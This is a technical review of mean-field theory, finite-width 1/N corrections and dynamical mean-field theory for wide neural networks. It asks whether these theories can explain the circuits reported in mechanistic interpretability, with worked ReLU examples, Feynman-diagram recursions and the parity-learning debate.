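# Finite-width and perturbative corrections to mean-field theory as explanations of neural network circuits

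## Wide networks, independent neurons and what a circuit requires

Mean-field theory is a method from statistical physics for systems with very many interacting parts. It replaces the interactions with one average influence and works out how a single part behaves under it. Around 2018, several groups applied the method to artificial neural networks with very wide layers. They found that as a layer's width (its number of neurons) grows without bound, its neurons come to behave like independent draws from one probability distribution, so that distribution describes the whole layer. Because real layers have finite width, theorists add finite-width corrections to the infinite-width prediction, usually terms proportional to one over the number of neurons. The approach is perturbative when they compute successive corrections as an expansion in a small quantity.

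Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study trained networks to find the algorithms they implement, report finding circuits. A circuit is a small set of neurons or features, together with their connections, that carries out an identifiable computation. Each neuron in a circuit has a particular function, which is often useful only because another neuron has a matching one. This looks quite unlike a set of independent draws, and it is an open question whether a corrected or extended mean-field theory can account for it.

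### A layer and its kernel

A fully connected network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and passes it through L hidden layers of N neurons each. N is the width. Every neuron in the first layer forms a weighted sum of the inputs, its preactivation, which for neuron i is zᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x/√d if one leaves out constant offsets. The neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, for instance the function that turns negative numbers into zero, and neurons in the next layer form weighted sums of the results. Hanin (2026), in *Neural Networks*, a primer for mathematicians, writes the output of a network with a single hidden layer as

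f(x) = (1/(γ√N)) · Σᵢ aᵢ φ(zᵢ(x)),

where aᵢ is the weight from neuron i to the output and γ is a number the theorist chooses. Before training, all the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers. With γ = 1 the sum carries a factor 1/√N; with γ = √N it carries 1/N. Nearly everything below turns on that choice.

The other object a reader needs is the kernel, a table with one entry for each pair of inputs:

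K(x, x′) = (1/N) · Σᵢ φ(zᵢ(x)) φ(zᵢ(x′)).

A large entry means the layer responds similarly to the two inputs. The kernel is an average over neurons, so relabeling them does not change it.

### Dividing by √N: neurons that barely move

When γ = 1, the output of the untrained network is a sum of N independent terms with mean zero, divided by √N, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a Gaussian as N grows. The outputs on any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, that is, f approaches a Gaussian process. Its covariance is the average value of the kernel.

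For deeper networks, the argument goes one layer at a time. If we fix all the weights up to some layer, each preactivation in the next layer is a sum of fixed numbers with Gaussian weights, so it is exactly Gaussian. The neurons in that layer are also exactly independent, because each has its own incoming weights. They all have the same covariance across inputs, which is proportional to the kernel of the layer below. When the lower weights are random too, that kernel is slightly random at finite N, and the neurons above are slightly dependent because they share it. As N grows, the kernel converges to its expected value and this dependence disappears, leaving a deterministic recursion that computes each layer's kernel from the one below.

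The scaling matters most during training. Under gradient descent with small steps and learning rate η, the speed at which the output changes depends on the tangent kernel, which is the inner product of the output's gradients at two inputs, taken with respect to all the weights. In this network the tangent kernel is an average of N per-neuron terms, divided by γ², so the output changes at a speed of order η/γ². A single preactivation changes more slowly, at a speed of order η/(γ√N), because the gradient reaches wᵢ only through the factor aᵢ/(γ√N).

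With γ = 1, the learning rate must stay of order one to keep the output from exploding, so each preactivation shifts by only about 1/√N. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, that is roughly one percent of its starting size. The output can still change substantially, because N shifts of size 1/√N, each entering the output with weight 1/√N, add up to something of order one. But such small shifts hardly change the gradients. Hanin makes this precise using the matrix of second derivatives of the output, which splits into one block per neuron, each of order 1/√N at the start. The tangent kernel therefore stays close to its initial value throughout training, and learning reduces to regression with a fixed kernel. Theorists call this the lazy regime.

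The lazy regime is easy to analyse but a poor model of what networks do. In this limit, a network's hidden activations on a given example do not change from their initial values. Theorists disagree about how to define feature learning, but all agree that it requires these activations to change, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

### Dividing by N: a distribution that moves

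Now set γ = √N and raise the learning rate in proportion to N. Both speeds become of order one, so the hidden neurons and the output change together. The output is now a plain average over neurons, and one can write it as an integral:

f(x) = ∫ a φ(w·x/√d) dμ(a, w).

Here μ is the distribution that puts weight 1/N on the parameters of each neuron. Networks of every width correspond to distributions on the same space, which makes the infinite limit easy to state.

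For squared error on D training examples, the parameters of neuron i follow the downhill gradient of

(1/D) · Σ (f(x) − y) · aᵢ φ(zᵢ(x)),

where y is the correct answer for x, the sum runs over the training set and the error f(x) − y counts as given. The other neurons enter only through that error, and each of them contributes a share of 1/N to it. A neuron thus moves in a landscape that the whole population determines, and the population is nothing more than the neurons moving in it. This is the mean-field regime.

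Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues showed this contrast in a 2019 experiment, which Simon and colleagues reproduce. They trained a network of 200 hidden neurons to imitate a target network of three, on two-dimensional inputs. With the output multiplied by 30, the hidden weights barely moved even though the error fell. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the target's three neurons. So a finite network can show either behaviour, and in the second case the arrangement of its weights reflects the task.

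In the limit of infinite N, the neurons stay independent during training. Their starting weights are drawn independently, and they influence each other only through the error, which follows a fixed, non-random path in this limit. Each neuron's history then depends only on its own starting weights and this shared error path, so the histories of any two neurons are independent. Mathematicians call this propagation of chaos, a term from the theory of gases, where "chaos" means statistical independence. More precisely, for any fixed number k of neurons and any time t, their joint distribution approaches that of k independent draws as N goes to infinity.

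The theorem allows more structure than one might expect. The neurons are independent over the random draw of initial weights, but they need not be independent across inputs. Two neurons that end training with similar weights will respond to the same inputs, even though their initial weights were drawn separately. Also, k stays fixed while N grows, so the theorem covers any small group of neurons but not a statement about the whole layer at once, such as "exactly one neuron in this layer does this job".

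Deep networks are harder to analyse because neurons in adjacent hidden layers share weights and the number of weights per neuron grows with N. In 2022, Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan handled this by describing each neuron through its preactivation on every training example and the sensitivity of the output to that neuron. The neurons then interact only through kernels. When N is large, one configuration of the kernels, called a saddle point, dominates the calculation, and given those kernels the neurons are again independent. Hanin describes the argument as having a physics level of rigour and lists a proof as an open problem. The argument also assumes that the training set size D stays fixed as N grows. Nobody has extended it to D and N growing together, except in the special case of deep linear networks. This is a serious gap because practitioners train models on datasets far larger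 than the models' widths.

### Tensor programs

The two scalings represent the only two families of infinite-width limits in which training neither stalls nor blows up. Greg Yang and collaborators showed this in a series of papers called Tensor Programs, which give a general method for tracking activations and gradients through a network of any depth as its width N goes to infinity. They write each setting, such as the learning rate, as a constant times a power of N, and work out which powers give a stable limit where the network still learns. The features stay fixed in one family, as in the lazy regime, and evolve in the other. The prescription from the second family in which every layer learns as much as it stably can is called maximal update parameterisation, or µP.

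µP has a practical use. Engineers who adopt it can tune the learning rate on a small model and keep the same value for a large one. In tests with transformers, the architecture behind language models, on a standard text dataset, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the usual scaling and stayed nearly constant under µP. Simon and colleagues add that the theory is asymptotic and does not fully explain why the transfer works so well at the widths people actually use. For circuits the success is only indirect evidence. It confirms that wide networks approach a limit in which features evolve, and leaves open what those features are.

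### What interpretability researchers find

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2025) presents some of the most fully worked-out circuits to date. The team trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it, freezing every other node at its average activation. A node is a single neuron or a single channel through which a component reads or writes.

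The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with equal performance on general text prediction. The circuit for closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head, a component that copies information from one position in the text to another, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The model then predicts the matching mark.

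Gao and colleagues found that freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, while freezing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged it. In a harder test, they used one circuit to predict the full model's errors on new inputs, which is much better evidence for an explanation than fitting the old inputs. The circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. This mechanism implies two mistakes, and the full model made both. It closed a flat list with two brackets when an earlier comment contained stray open brackets, and it closed very long nested lists with only one because their length diluted the signal.

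However, the team imposed sparsity on these models, which needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. The team also chose the three circuits that it interpreted by hand for their apparent simplicity. The size of these circuits is therefore weak evidence of how small circuits are in models without imposed sparsity.

For ordinary models, the best comparison comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Single neurons in such models usually respond to many unrelated things, so they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature and generally involves many neurons. They studied how two language models, Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B, make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the girls that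 the teacher sees have". To score a set of nodes, they replaced everything outside it with average values and measured the share of the model's performance that remained.

About 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took some 1,500 and 50,000 neurons to account for half. The features also had recognisable roles. Some detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start and end of the intervening clause, and the rest promote the right form of the verb. The comparison somewhat favours features, because the node counts include "error" nodes, each of which combines everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct at some point in the network. The circuits small enough to annotate by hand, with 86 and 223 nodes, recovered only about a fifth of the performance. Marks and colleagues establish that a modest number of directions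 accounts for much of the performance in an ordinary network, but they do not find the same for neurons.

### Four requirements

From these findings one can draw up what a theory of wide networks has to deliver before it explains a circuit.

1. Distinct roles. Different neurons or features must do different things, as the quotation-mark detector and the quotation-type classifier do.
2. Matching connections between layers. The attention head closes strings correctly only because it uses the detector to decide where to look and the classifier to decide what to copy. If the two swapped places, the same parts would compute something else.
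3. Few components. A circuit is a small part of the network, so the theory must explain why most neurons or features are irrelevant to a given task.
4. Derivation from the task. The roles, the connections and the small number must follow from the data and the training procedure. A theorist who builds a circuit by choosing the weights shows that the theory can represent it, which is less than showing that the theory predicts it.

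A network with a single hidden layer can meet the second requirement only in a weak form. Each neuron has its own incoming weights wᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ, so one draw from a distribution can set both. A weight between two hidden layers belongs to a pair of neurons, so it is harder to describe with a distribution over single neurons.

### The argument from independence

The argument against the infinite-width limit is that neurons in a layer are independent in that limit, while a circuit needs coordinated neurons. On this argument, the limit cannot contain circuits. Trained networks do contain them, so those circuits must come from the corrections that the limit leaves out.

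The premise that neurons are independent has good support, apart from the gaps already mentioned for deep networks and large datasets. But neurons are independent only given their shared background, as Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan state in *Mean field sequence*. This condition makes possible a reply that builds Boolean circuits in infinitely wide networks.

The premise about coordination is less clear, because "coordinated" can mean two things. Drawing each neuron independently cannot guarantee that a layer as a whole satisfies a rule. For example, a computation might require that no input switch on more than two neurons in a layer. If each of 1,000 neurons independently has a one in 1,000 chance of responding to a given input, one neuron responds on average, but three or more respond in about 8 percent of such layers. Over a hundred unrelated inputs, it is almost certain that at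 least one will switch on more than two neurons.

Suppose instead that the computation only needs some neurons of type A and some of type B, and that the next layer adds up the contributions of each type. If the distribution puts one percent of its weight on each type, then 1,000 independent draws will contain about ten of each, and the chance of having no type A neurons is roughly one in 23,000. The neurons have distinct roles even though nothing coordinates them. However, the number of neurons of each type grows in proportion to the layer's width. A layer of a million neurons has about 10,000 of each type, which is hard to reconcile with the third requirement unless one counts types rather than neurons.

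So the conclusion that the limit contains no circuits follows for computations of the first sort but is doubtful for the second. Vaintrob and Greenspan go further and say that mean-field theory already accounts for the well-known modular addition circuit.

Showing that the infinite-width limit has no circuits does not show that corrections to it supply them. A correction of order 1/N changes a prediction only slightly, but a network that closes strings correctly differs substantially from one that does not. The corrections might add up, since a layer of N neurons has about N²/2 pairs. Or it might be better to keep the infinite limit and drop a different assumption, such as that all neurons start from the same distribution or that they all end up in the same state.

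### What theorists hope for, and one sceptic's revision

If the argument succeeded, it would challenge a view that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis and say many theorists share. The hypothesis is that most practical networks can be understood as noisy approximations to infinite networks, much as a grid of points approximates a smooth curve. On this view, finite size saves computation but typically makes performance worse. Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit available only from finite size would refute the hypothesis. Circuits would be such a benefit if they perform a network's useful computation and exist only at finite width.

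The same authors hope that a mathematical theory of training will support interpretability. They want it to show when common assumptions of that field hold, such as that features are directions in activation space and that circuits sit in identifiable parts of a network, and to explain how circuits form during training. But they expect the theory to describe coarse, aggregate statistics. In *Quick Paper Review*, a response to their paper, the AI researcher Lawrence Chan objected that such a theory offers no hope of understanding the algorithms in any particular network.

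Within days, Chan partly retracted this criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. After rereading the literature, Chan concluded that mean-field theory and tensor programs form a real research tradition, with cumulative progress and predictions that experiments have confirmed, and now recommends them to mathematically minded newcomers. But Chan still considers it far from established that any theory explains why trained networks generalise or which features they learn.

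## Corrections in powers of one over width around a random network

If the infinite-width limit leaves out coordination between neurons, one can calculate the missing part in successive powers of 1/N. The algebra is long, and *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) replaces much of it with diagrams, which fixed rules convert into formulas. The paper expands around a network in the lazy regime with randomly initialized weights, so this approach would have to explain a circuit as the result of small corrections to a random network.

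### Cumulants

The quantities they compute are cumulants. The joint cumulant of several random variables is the average of their product, minus every contribution that comes from averages over smaller groups of them. For two variables it is the covariance. For four variables with mean zero it is

E[z₁z₂z₃z₄] − E[z₁z₂]E[z₃z₄] − E[z₁z₃]E[z₂z₄] − E[z₁z₄]E[z₂z₃],

where E stands for an average over random networks. If the variables are jointly Gaussian this is exactly zero, because covariances determine everything about a Gaussian with mean zero. Cumulants of three preactivations vanish too, since reversing the sign of all the weights into a layer reverses its preactivations and is equally probable. The cumulant of four preactivations is therefore the first one that can reveal a departure from the Gaussian shape.

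### Any two neurons in the second layer

A short calculation shows what this cumulant amounts to for a pair of neurons. Take a network whose neurons apply ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Feed it one input, scaled so that every first-layer preactivation is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Give the weights into the second layer a variance of 2/N. The 2 makes up for the half of the signal that ReLU discards, so the typical size of the preactivations stays the same from layer to layer. Once the first layer's weights are fixed, the second-layer preactivations are independent Gaussians, all with the same variance:

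S = (2/N) · Σⱼ φ(zⱼ)².

This is twice the first layer's kernel entry for the input, and it differs a little from one random network to the next. Each term 2φ(zⱼ)² has mean 1 and mean square 6, so its variance is 5. S is an average of N such terms, so it has mean 1 and variance 5/N.

Given S, the squared preactivations of any two neurons in the second layer are independent and each has mean S, so their product has mean S². The average of S² over random networks is 1 + 5/N, whereas fully independent neurons would give 1. The two squares therefore have covariance 5/N, which is a correlation of about 0.0025 in a layer of 1,000 neurons. The preactivations themselves remain uncorrelated, so one neuron's value gives some information about the size of the other's but none about its sign.

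Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, express the same fact as a conditional variance. If one second-layer preactivation has the value z₁, the variance of another is, to first order, 1 + (5/2N)(z₁² − 1). With N = 100 and z₁ = 3, the variance rises from 1 to 1.2. They trace feature learning to this dependence, which they compare to the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that cells active together become associated.

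They also note that the formula holds for any two distinct neurons. It gives every pair the same value, whereas a circuit involves particular pairs, such as the quotation-mark detector and the quotation-type classifier.

Equal covariances alone do not rule out a hidden pairing of neurons. The neurons of a layer are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so all pairs must have the same covariance. If training always linked exactly two neurons, but a different two in each run, all pairs would still have the same covariance across runs. The random network has no hidden pairing because its neurons are exactly independent given the weights below. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs* (Celli, 2026) takes this independence as a starting point. The whole 5/N comes from the shared number S, and once S is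 known, the first neuron gives no further information about the second. Higher powers of 1/N describe the fluctuations of S more precisely, but they cannot change this.

### Free fields and interactions

Field theorists describe a system by its action, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of each configuration. For a single input, Roberts and Yaida write the action of a layer as

(g/2) · Σᵢ zᵢ² − (v/8) · Σᵢ Σₖ zᵢ² zₖ² + …

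The first sum alone describes independent Gaussian neurons. Physicists call such a system a free field, because its particles pass through one another without effect. The second sum couples the neurons, so it represents an interaction. Its strength v is the same for all pairs of neurons and proportional to 1/N, with a value of 5/N in the ReLU example. The infinite-width limit therefore corresponds to the free theory, and the finite-width corrections correspond to interactions. In *The edge of chaos*, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2022) construct a field theory for a broad class of networks and stress that nothing in it is intrinsically quantum. The theory uses methods from quantum field theory to describe ordinary probabilistic randomness.

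### One diagram and its recursion

In particle physics, a Feynman diagram is a drawing that stands for one term in a long sum. The diagram for the cumulant of four preactivations in layer ℓ + 1, two from neuron i and two from neuron k, has four outer lines, one per preactivation. The two lines of neuron i meet at a point, and a single inner line leads from that point down to some neuron j in layer ℓ. The two lines of neuron k do the same. Each meeting point contributes a factor C/N, the variance of the weights (C = 2 in the example). Each inner line represents the amount by which the squared output φ(zⱼ)² differs from its average.

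There are two ways to complete the drawing. In the first, both inner lines end on the same neuron, where a white blob stands for a Gaussian average over that neuron's preactivation. There are N possible neurons, and the meeting points give two factors of 1/N, so this term has order 1/N. In the second, the inner lines end on two different neurons. These are correlated only through their four-preactivation cumulant in layer ℓ, so the drawing has two blobs joined by a symbol for that cumulant. The cumulant has order 1/N, and the roughly N² pairs of neurons cancel the two factors from the meeting points, so this term also has order 1/N. The sum of the many weak correlations between pairs is therefore no larger in order than the new contribution from each layer.

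Write V_ℓ/N for the cumulant in layer ℓ. For the ReLU example the two drawings give

V_{ℓ+1} = V_ℓ + 5.

The first layer is exactly Gaussian, so V₁ = 0, and the second layer has the value 5 found above.

Other researchers had already worked out diagrams of this kind for preactivations. Training depends on the tangent kernel, which is harder to handle because it is quadratic in the weights. Guillen and colleagues draw its fluctuations as dotted lines and those of the preactivations as solid ones. In one part of the cumulant of two preactivations and one tangent-kernel fluctuation, a solid line meets a dotted line at each of two points, and each inner line carries the neuron's output φ times its slope φ′. Again the inner lines can end on one neuron or on two. The rules allow no other drawing at order 1/N, so the recursion has two terms. Guillen and colleagues proved that their rules reproduce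 the recursions Roberts and Yaida had derived by long calculation, and that the rules extend to every order in 1/N once one adds symbols for larger cumulants. In their summary for the ICML conference, they say that derivations of several pages shrink to a few lines.

### How accurate the corrections are

To test the formulas, Guillen and colleagues solved the recursions numerically for a network with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. They compared the results at the fourth layer with averages over 100,000 random networks for the tangent kernel and a million for the preactivations. From a width of about 20, the corrected values agreed closely with the sampled averages, and more closely than the infinite-width values did.

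For ReLU, they found that the average of the tangent kernel's diagonal, which compares each input with itself, needs no finite-width correction at all. Earlier authors had proved this for ReLU, and the diagrams extend it to every scale-invariant activation function, meaning one for which doubling the input doubles the output. The reason is easy to see for the ordinary kernel. Doubling S in one layer doubles its expected value in the next, so the average in the next layer depends only on the average in this one, not on the fluctuations. In a sample of five million four-layer ReLU networks, the average diagonal entry matched its infinite-width value at each width, while the average entry for two different inputs approached its infinite-width value only as the width grew. The theorem applies only to averages over networks. Individual networks still vary around the average, as in the example,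 where S has mean exactly 1 and variance 5/N.

All these comparisons use untrained networks. They show that the theory describes the statistics of random weights very well, which is easier than describing trained networks.

Celli supplies a guarantee that sampling cannot. The method is an Edgeworth expansion, which multiplies a Gaussian density by a polynomial built from cumulants. In the ReLU example the first such correction to the density of a second-layer preactivation is the factor

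1 + (5/8N)(z⁴ − 6z² + 3),

where the 5 is again the variance of the kernel. Celli measures error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Carrying the expansion to order 4m − 1 leaves an error of at most a constant times 1/Nᵐ. If the Gaussian has the same covariance as the finite network, the error is also at least a smaller constant times 1/Nᵐ, so the rate cannot improve.

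However, adding terms can make the approximation worse at a given width. Celli finds that the simpler corrections mostly fit narrow networks better than the plain Gaussian does, but the next full order contains a degree-eight polynomial whose oscillations spoil the fit. Celli plots that order at a width of 1,000 because a narrower network would not suppress the oscillations. The bounds also apply only to a fixed, finite set of inputs. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) points out this limitation and takes a first step towards bounds on the whole function.

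### Depth over width

The size of the corrections depends on depth as well as width. In the ReLU example, the covariance between two squares grows by 5/N with each layer and reaches 5(ℓ − 1)/N in layer ℓ. It stays below 0.03 in a network with 50 layers of 10,000 neurons. With 30 layers of 200 neurons, the largest size in one of Guillen and colleagues' experiments, it reaches about 0.7, which is not small.

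Roberts and Yaida found the same linear growth for other activation functions once they had adjusted for the overall size of the preactivations. The coefficient is 2/3 for tanh, compared with 5 for ReLU. They concluded that the right expansion parameter is the ratio of depth to width, L/N. When the ratio is practically zero, neurons do not interact and the infinite-width limit is a decent description. When it is small but not negligible, the first correction makes the description accurate. When it is far above one, random networks differ too much from one another for an average to describe them, and they behave chaotically. Most practical networks have a small ratio, so Roberts and Yaida expect the first correction to suffice for them. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) describes the growth with depth in physicists' terms, with the infinite-width limit as an unstable fixed point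 that successive layers move the network away from.

Grosvenor and Jefferson derived an expansion in the same ratio by a different method. Their networks include recurrent ones, which apply the same layer repeatedly. The diagrams in their expansion closely match those of the O(N) vector model, a standard system in physics whose N components are interchangeable. They calculated how finite width changes the depth to which a signal can travel through a random network. Their series is valid only when the initial weights are small enough, and it breaks down at the critical point, the boundary between networks in which signals fade and networks in which they become chaotic. This limitation matters because networks that start near the boundary can train at far greater depths. Roberts and Yaida avoid it by following the distribution layer by layer, which they do at the critical point itself.

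### What a corrected network learns

Corrections to random networks help to explain circuits only if they change what training does. In *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (2019), Dyer and Gur-Ari applied the diagrams to training, derived formulas for the higher-order terms, and tested them experimentally. Sho Yaida began studying finite-width corrections to the Gaussian limit at about the same time, and his book with Daniel Roberts describes training to first order in 1/N.

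At infinite width, training depends only on the network's output and its first derivatives with respect to the weights. At order 1/N, the second and third derivatives matter too. In the lecture slides *Effective Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, Yaida calls the tangent kernel "frozen" at infinite width and "defrosted" at order 1/N. When the kernel changes during training, hidden representations respond to the data and the trained network depends on the learning algorithm, neither of which happens in the infinite-width (lazy) limit.

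Roberts and Yaida illustrate the change with Bayesian learning, in which the distribution of random networks is the prior and the training data turn it into a posterior. In a finite-width network with two outputs, the training labels for the second output influence predictions for the first because the interaction term couples them, which doesn't happen at infinite width. A similar coupling between layers shifts the distribution of the last hidden layer once the labels are known, so the network learns features.

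This is real feature learning, and defenders of the theory can cite it in reply to critics. However, feature learning is a finite-width effect only outside the mean-field regime.

It is also a limited kind of feature learning. The interaction strength depends on the inputs and the architecture, and all neurons in a layer share it. The labels then shift the common distribution from which every neuron is drawn by an amount of order 1/N. The corrected distribution is a Gaussian times a low-degree polynomial. The polynomial can thicken the Gaussian's tails and sharpen its peak, but it cannot add a separate cluster of neurons far from zero. The correction therefore cannot describe a handful of specialised neurons among N, even though they too would change the distribution of a typical neuron by about 1/N. The theory describes a small change to the distribution that all neurons share and doesn't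 explain how individual neurons come to do different jobs.

These predictions are hard to check on real tasks. The exact Bayesian calculation needs a table with one entry for each ordered group of four training examples, or about a trillion entries for 1,000 examples. Gradient descent doesn't need this table, but Roberts and Yaida left their experimental comparisons out of the book because readers can easily repeat them. The published evidence for the theory is therefore stronger at initialisation than after training.

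### The test of parities

Vaintrob and Greenspan doubt that corrections can add much. They think the corrections help only where the Gaussian limit already performs well. They argue that on some tasks this limit needs exponentially many training examples while gradient descent does not, and that the corrections do not fix this.

Parities are the standard example. The input is a string of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The learner must work out which k bits matter from examples. Kernel regression does badly on this task. After D examples, its prediction is a weighted sum of D functions, one for each training input, and the labels affect only the weights. On uniformly random inputs, the parities of different sets of bits are uncorrelated, so a sum of D functions can capture, on average, at most a share of each parity equal to D divided by the number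 of parities.

For d = 50 and k = 5 there are 2,118,760 parities, so 10,000 examples capture, on average, less than half a percent of the target's variance. The kernel of a random, fully connected network treats all input bits alike, so no set of five bits does better than this average. For uniform inputs in general, *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) cites a result that kernel methods need d^Ω(k) dimensions, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to k.

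Networks that learn features can do better than kernel methods. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020), Daniely and Malach proved that gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer, whose width grows only polynomially with d, learns parities of small sets of bits for certain input distributions. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) reports that any kernel method of polynomial dimension and norm has a loss of at least 1/3 on the same task, where always answering zero gives a loss of 1.

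The choice of inputs matters because the input distribution in that proof contains information about the target. If the relevant bits can be any subset of the d bits, gradient descent with a small amount of noise also fails to learn the parity in polynomial time, according to *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020). Parities in general are therefore hard for both methods, and the objection applies only to the restricted cases that networks do learn.

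Celli also shows that, for a fixed training set, the posterior of a finite network differs from that of its Gaussian limit by at most a constant divided by N. So if the Gaussian limit fails to learn a parity from those examples, a wide enough network with the same scaling also fails when it learns by Bayes' rule, and a theory with 1/N corrections that predicts this failure is correct.

At moderate widths the answer is less certain, because the constant depends on the training set. Bayes' rule divides by the probability that the random network assigns to the training labels. That probability can become tiny as examples accumulate, so a small error in the prior can become a large error in the posterior. A network of moderate width might therefore learn a parity that its Gaussian limit cannot. But its predictions would then differ from the limit's by an amount of order one, and the second correction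 might not be smaller than the first.

Vaintrob and Greenspan are therefore right about networks that are very wide relative to the amount of training data. For other networks they offer no proof, and the lower bounds for kernel methods do not transfer directly, because a network with corrections no longer has fixed features. Still, a series that stops after one or two terms seems poorly suited to describing a network that computes a parity. Such a network needs neurons that respond strongly to k particular bits, whereas a random network's neurons are spread evenly over all directions of the input space. Theorists can instead expand around a network that has already learned features. In modular addition, they have also found solutions that no power series around the random network reaches.

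## Finite-width fluctuations around a network that learns features

In the mean-field regime, features evolve even at infinite width, so finite-width corrections have less to explain than in an expansion around a random network. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) calculated these corrections for deep networks in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, and the journal version (2024) adds evidence on where they fail. The expansion is in powers of 1/N, where N is the width, but it allows the features to change by any amount.

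They start from their 2022 infinite-width theory, a form of dynamical mean-field theory. Physicists developed this method for spin glasses and other disordered systems, as *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) recounts. The theory treats a whole training run as one random object whose randomness comes from the starting weights.

### From a training run to a single neuron

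The formula for the network's output uses γ = γ₀√N, where γ₀ stays fixed as N grows and controls how strongly the features move. As γ₀ goes to zero, training becomes lazy.

Under gradient descent, the weight from neuron j in one hidden layer to neuron i in the next changes at the rate

(γ₀/√N) · Σ Δ(x) gᵢ(x) φ(zⱼ(x)).

The sum runs over the training examples, Δ(x) is the current error on x, and gᵢ(x) measures how sensitive the output is to neuron i's preactivation. Adding up these changes gives the preactivation at time t:

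zᵢ(x, t) = (part due to the starting weights) + γ₀ ∫ Σ K(x, t; x′, s) Δ(x′, s) gᵢ(x′, s) ds.

Here K is the lower layer's kernel, extended to compare responses at two different times. The learned part depends on the individual neurons of the lower layer only through their average K. The gradients that travel back down the network depend in the same way on a second kernel, an average of products of the gᵢ.

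The part due to the starting weights is harder to calculate, because the lower layer's activity comes to depend on those weights during training. When Bordelon and Pehlevan average over the starting weights, response functions as well as kernels link the neurons. As the primer in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) explains, a response function measures how sensitive a neuron's activity is to a small change in its input.

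Let q stand for the complete list of these averaged quantities over the run, including the outputs. For a given q, the N neurons of a layer contribute N identical factors to the probability, so

p(q) ∝ exp(N · S(q)),

where S does not grow with N. For large N the probability concentrates around the saddle point q\*, where the slope of S is zero. There, each kernel is an average over the random history of a single neuron, and that history depends on the same kernels. To solve this circular problem, Bordelon and Pehlevan guess the kernels, simulate many single neurons in that background, average the results to get new kernels, and repeat until the kernels settle.

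### Curvature gives the fluctuations

At finite N, q varies from run to run, and it varies less the more sharply S falls away from q\*. For a single quantity with S = −(q − q\*)²/(2v) near the peak, q is Gaussian with variance v/N. For many quantities, the matrix of second derivatives of −S replaces 1/v, and its inverse gives the variances and covariances at order 1/N. The cubic terms in S shift the average of q, also by order 1/N.

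Two ingredients go into that matrix. One is the covariance that kernel entries would have if the neurons were independent draws in a fixed background:

(1/N) · (E[φ(z(x₁)) φ(z(x₂)) φ(z(x₃)) φ(z(x₄))] − K(x₁, x₂) K(x₃, x₄)).

The other is a set of sensitivities. If one layer's kernel happens to be too large, it changes the neurons above it and the network's outputs. This changes the errors, which change how every kernel in the network grows. Earlier versions of the theory left out the run-to-run variation in the errors, but when the network learns features, the equations do not close without it.

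### Variance in the lazy regime

When the tangent kernel never changes, the calculation takes a few lines. Consider one training example with target y, squared error and an output that starts at zero. Let the tangent kernel be λ + ε, where ε differs between networks and has variance κ/N. The error decays as y·exp(−(λ + ε)t), which differs from its infinite-width value by about −ε·t·y·exp(−λt). Its variance is therefore

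κ y² t² exp(−2λt) / N.

The variance grows until t = 1/λ, then shrinks to zero as the network fits the example. If the kernel typically varies by 10 percent, the error varies by about 3.7 percent of y at the peak.

With several examples, the variances along different eigenvectors of the kernel become coupled. Bordelon and Pehlevan checked the resulting equation against 500 ReLU networks with 100 hidden neurons each, trained almost lazily on ten random examples. The equation predicted the total variance well.

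### Feature learning reduces the variance

A linear network with one hidden layer, trained on one example, shows what changes when features move. Its output f and tangent kernel K obey

df/dt = KΔ and dK/dt = 4γ₀² f Δ,

so K² − 4γ₀²f² stays constant during training. If the output starts near zero and ends at y, the final kernel is √(K₀² + 4γ₀²y²), where K₀ is the initial one. With standard Gaussian weights, K₀ has mean 2 and standard deviation 2/√N. For y = 1 and γ₀ = 2, the kernel grows to about 4.5 while its standard deviation shrinks to about 0.9/√N. In relative terms the fluctuation is five times smaller than at the start. A network that begins with too small a kernel learns slowly, keeps a large error for longer, and so gains more kernel than the others.

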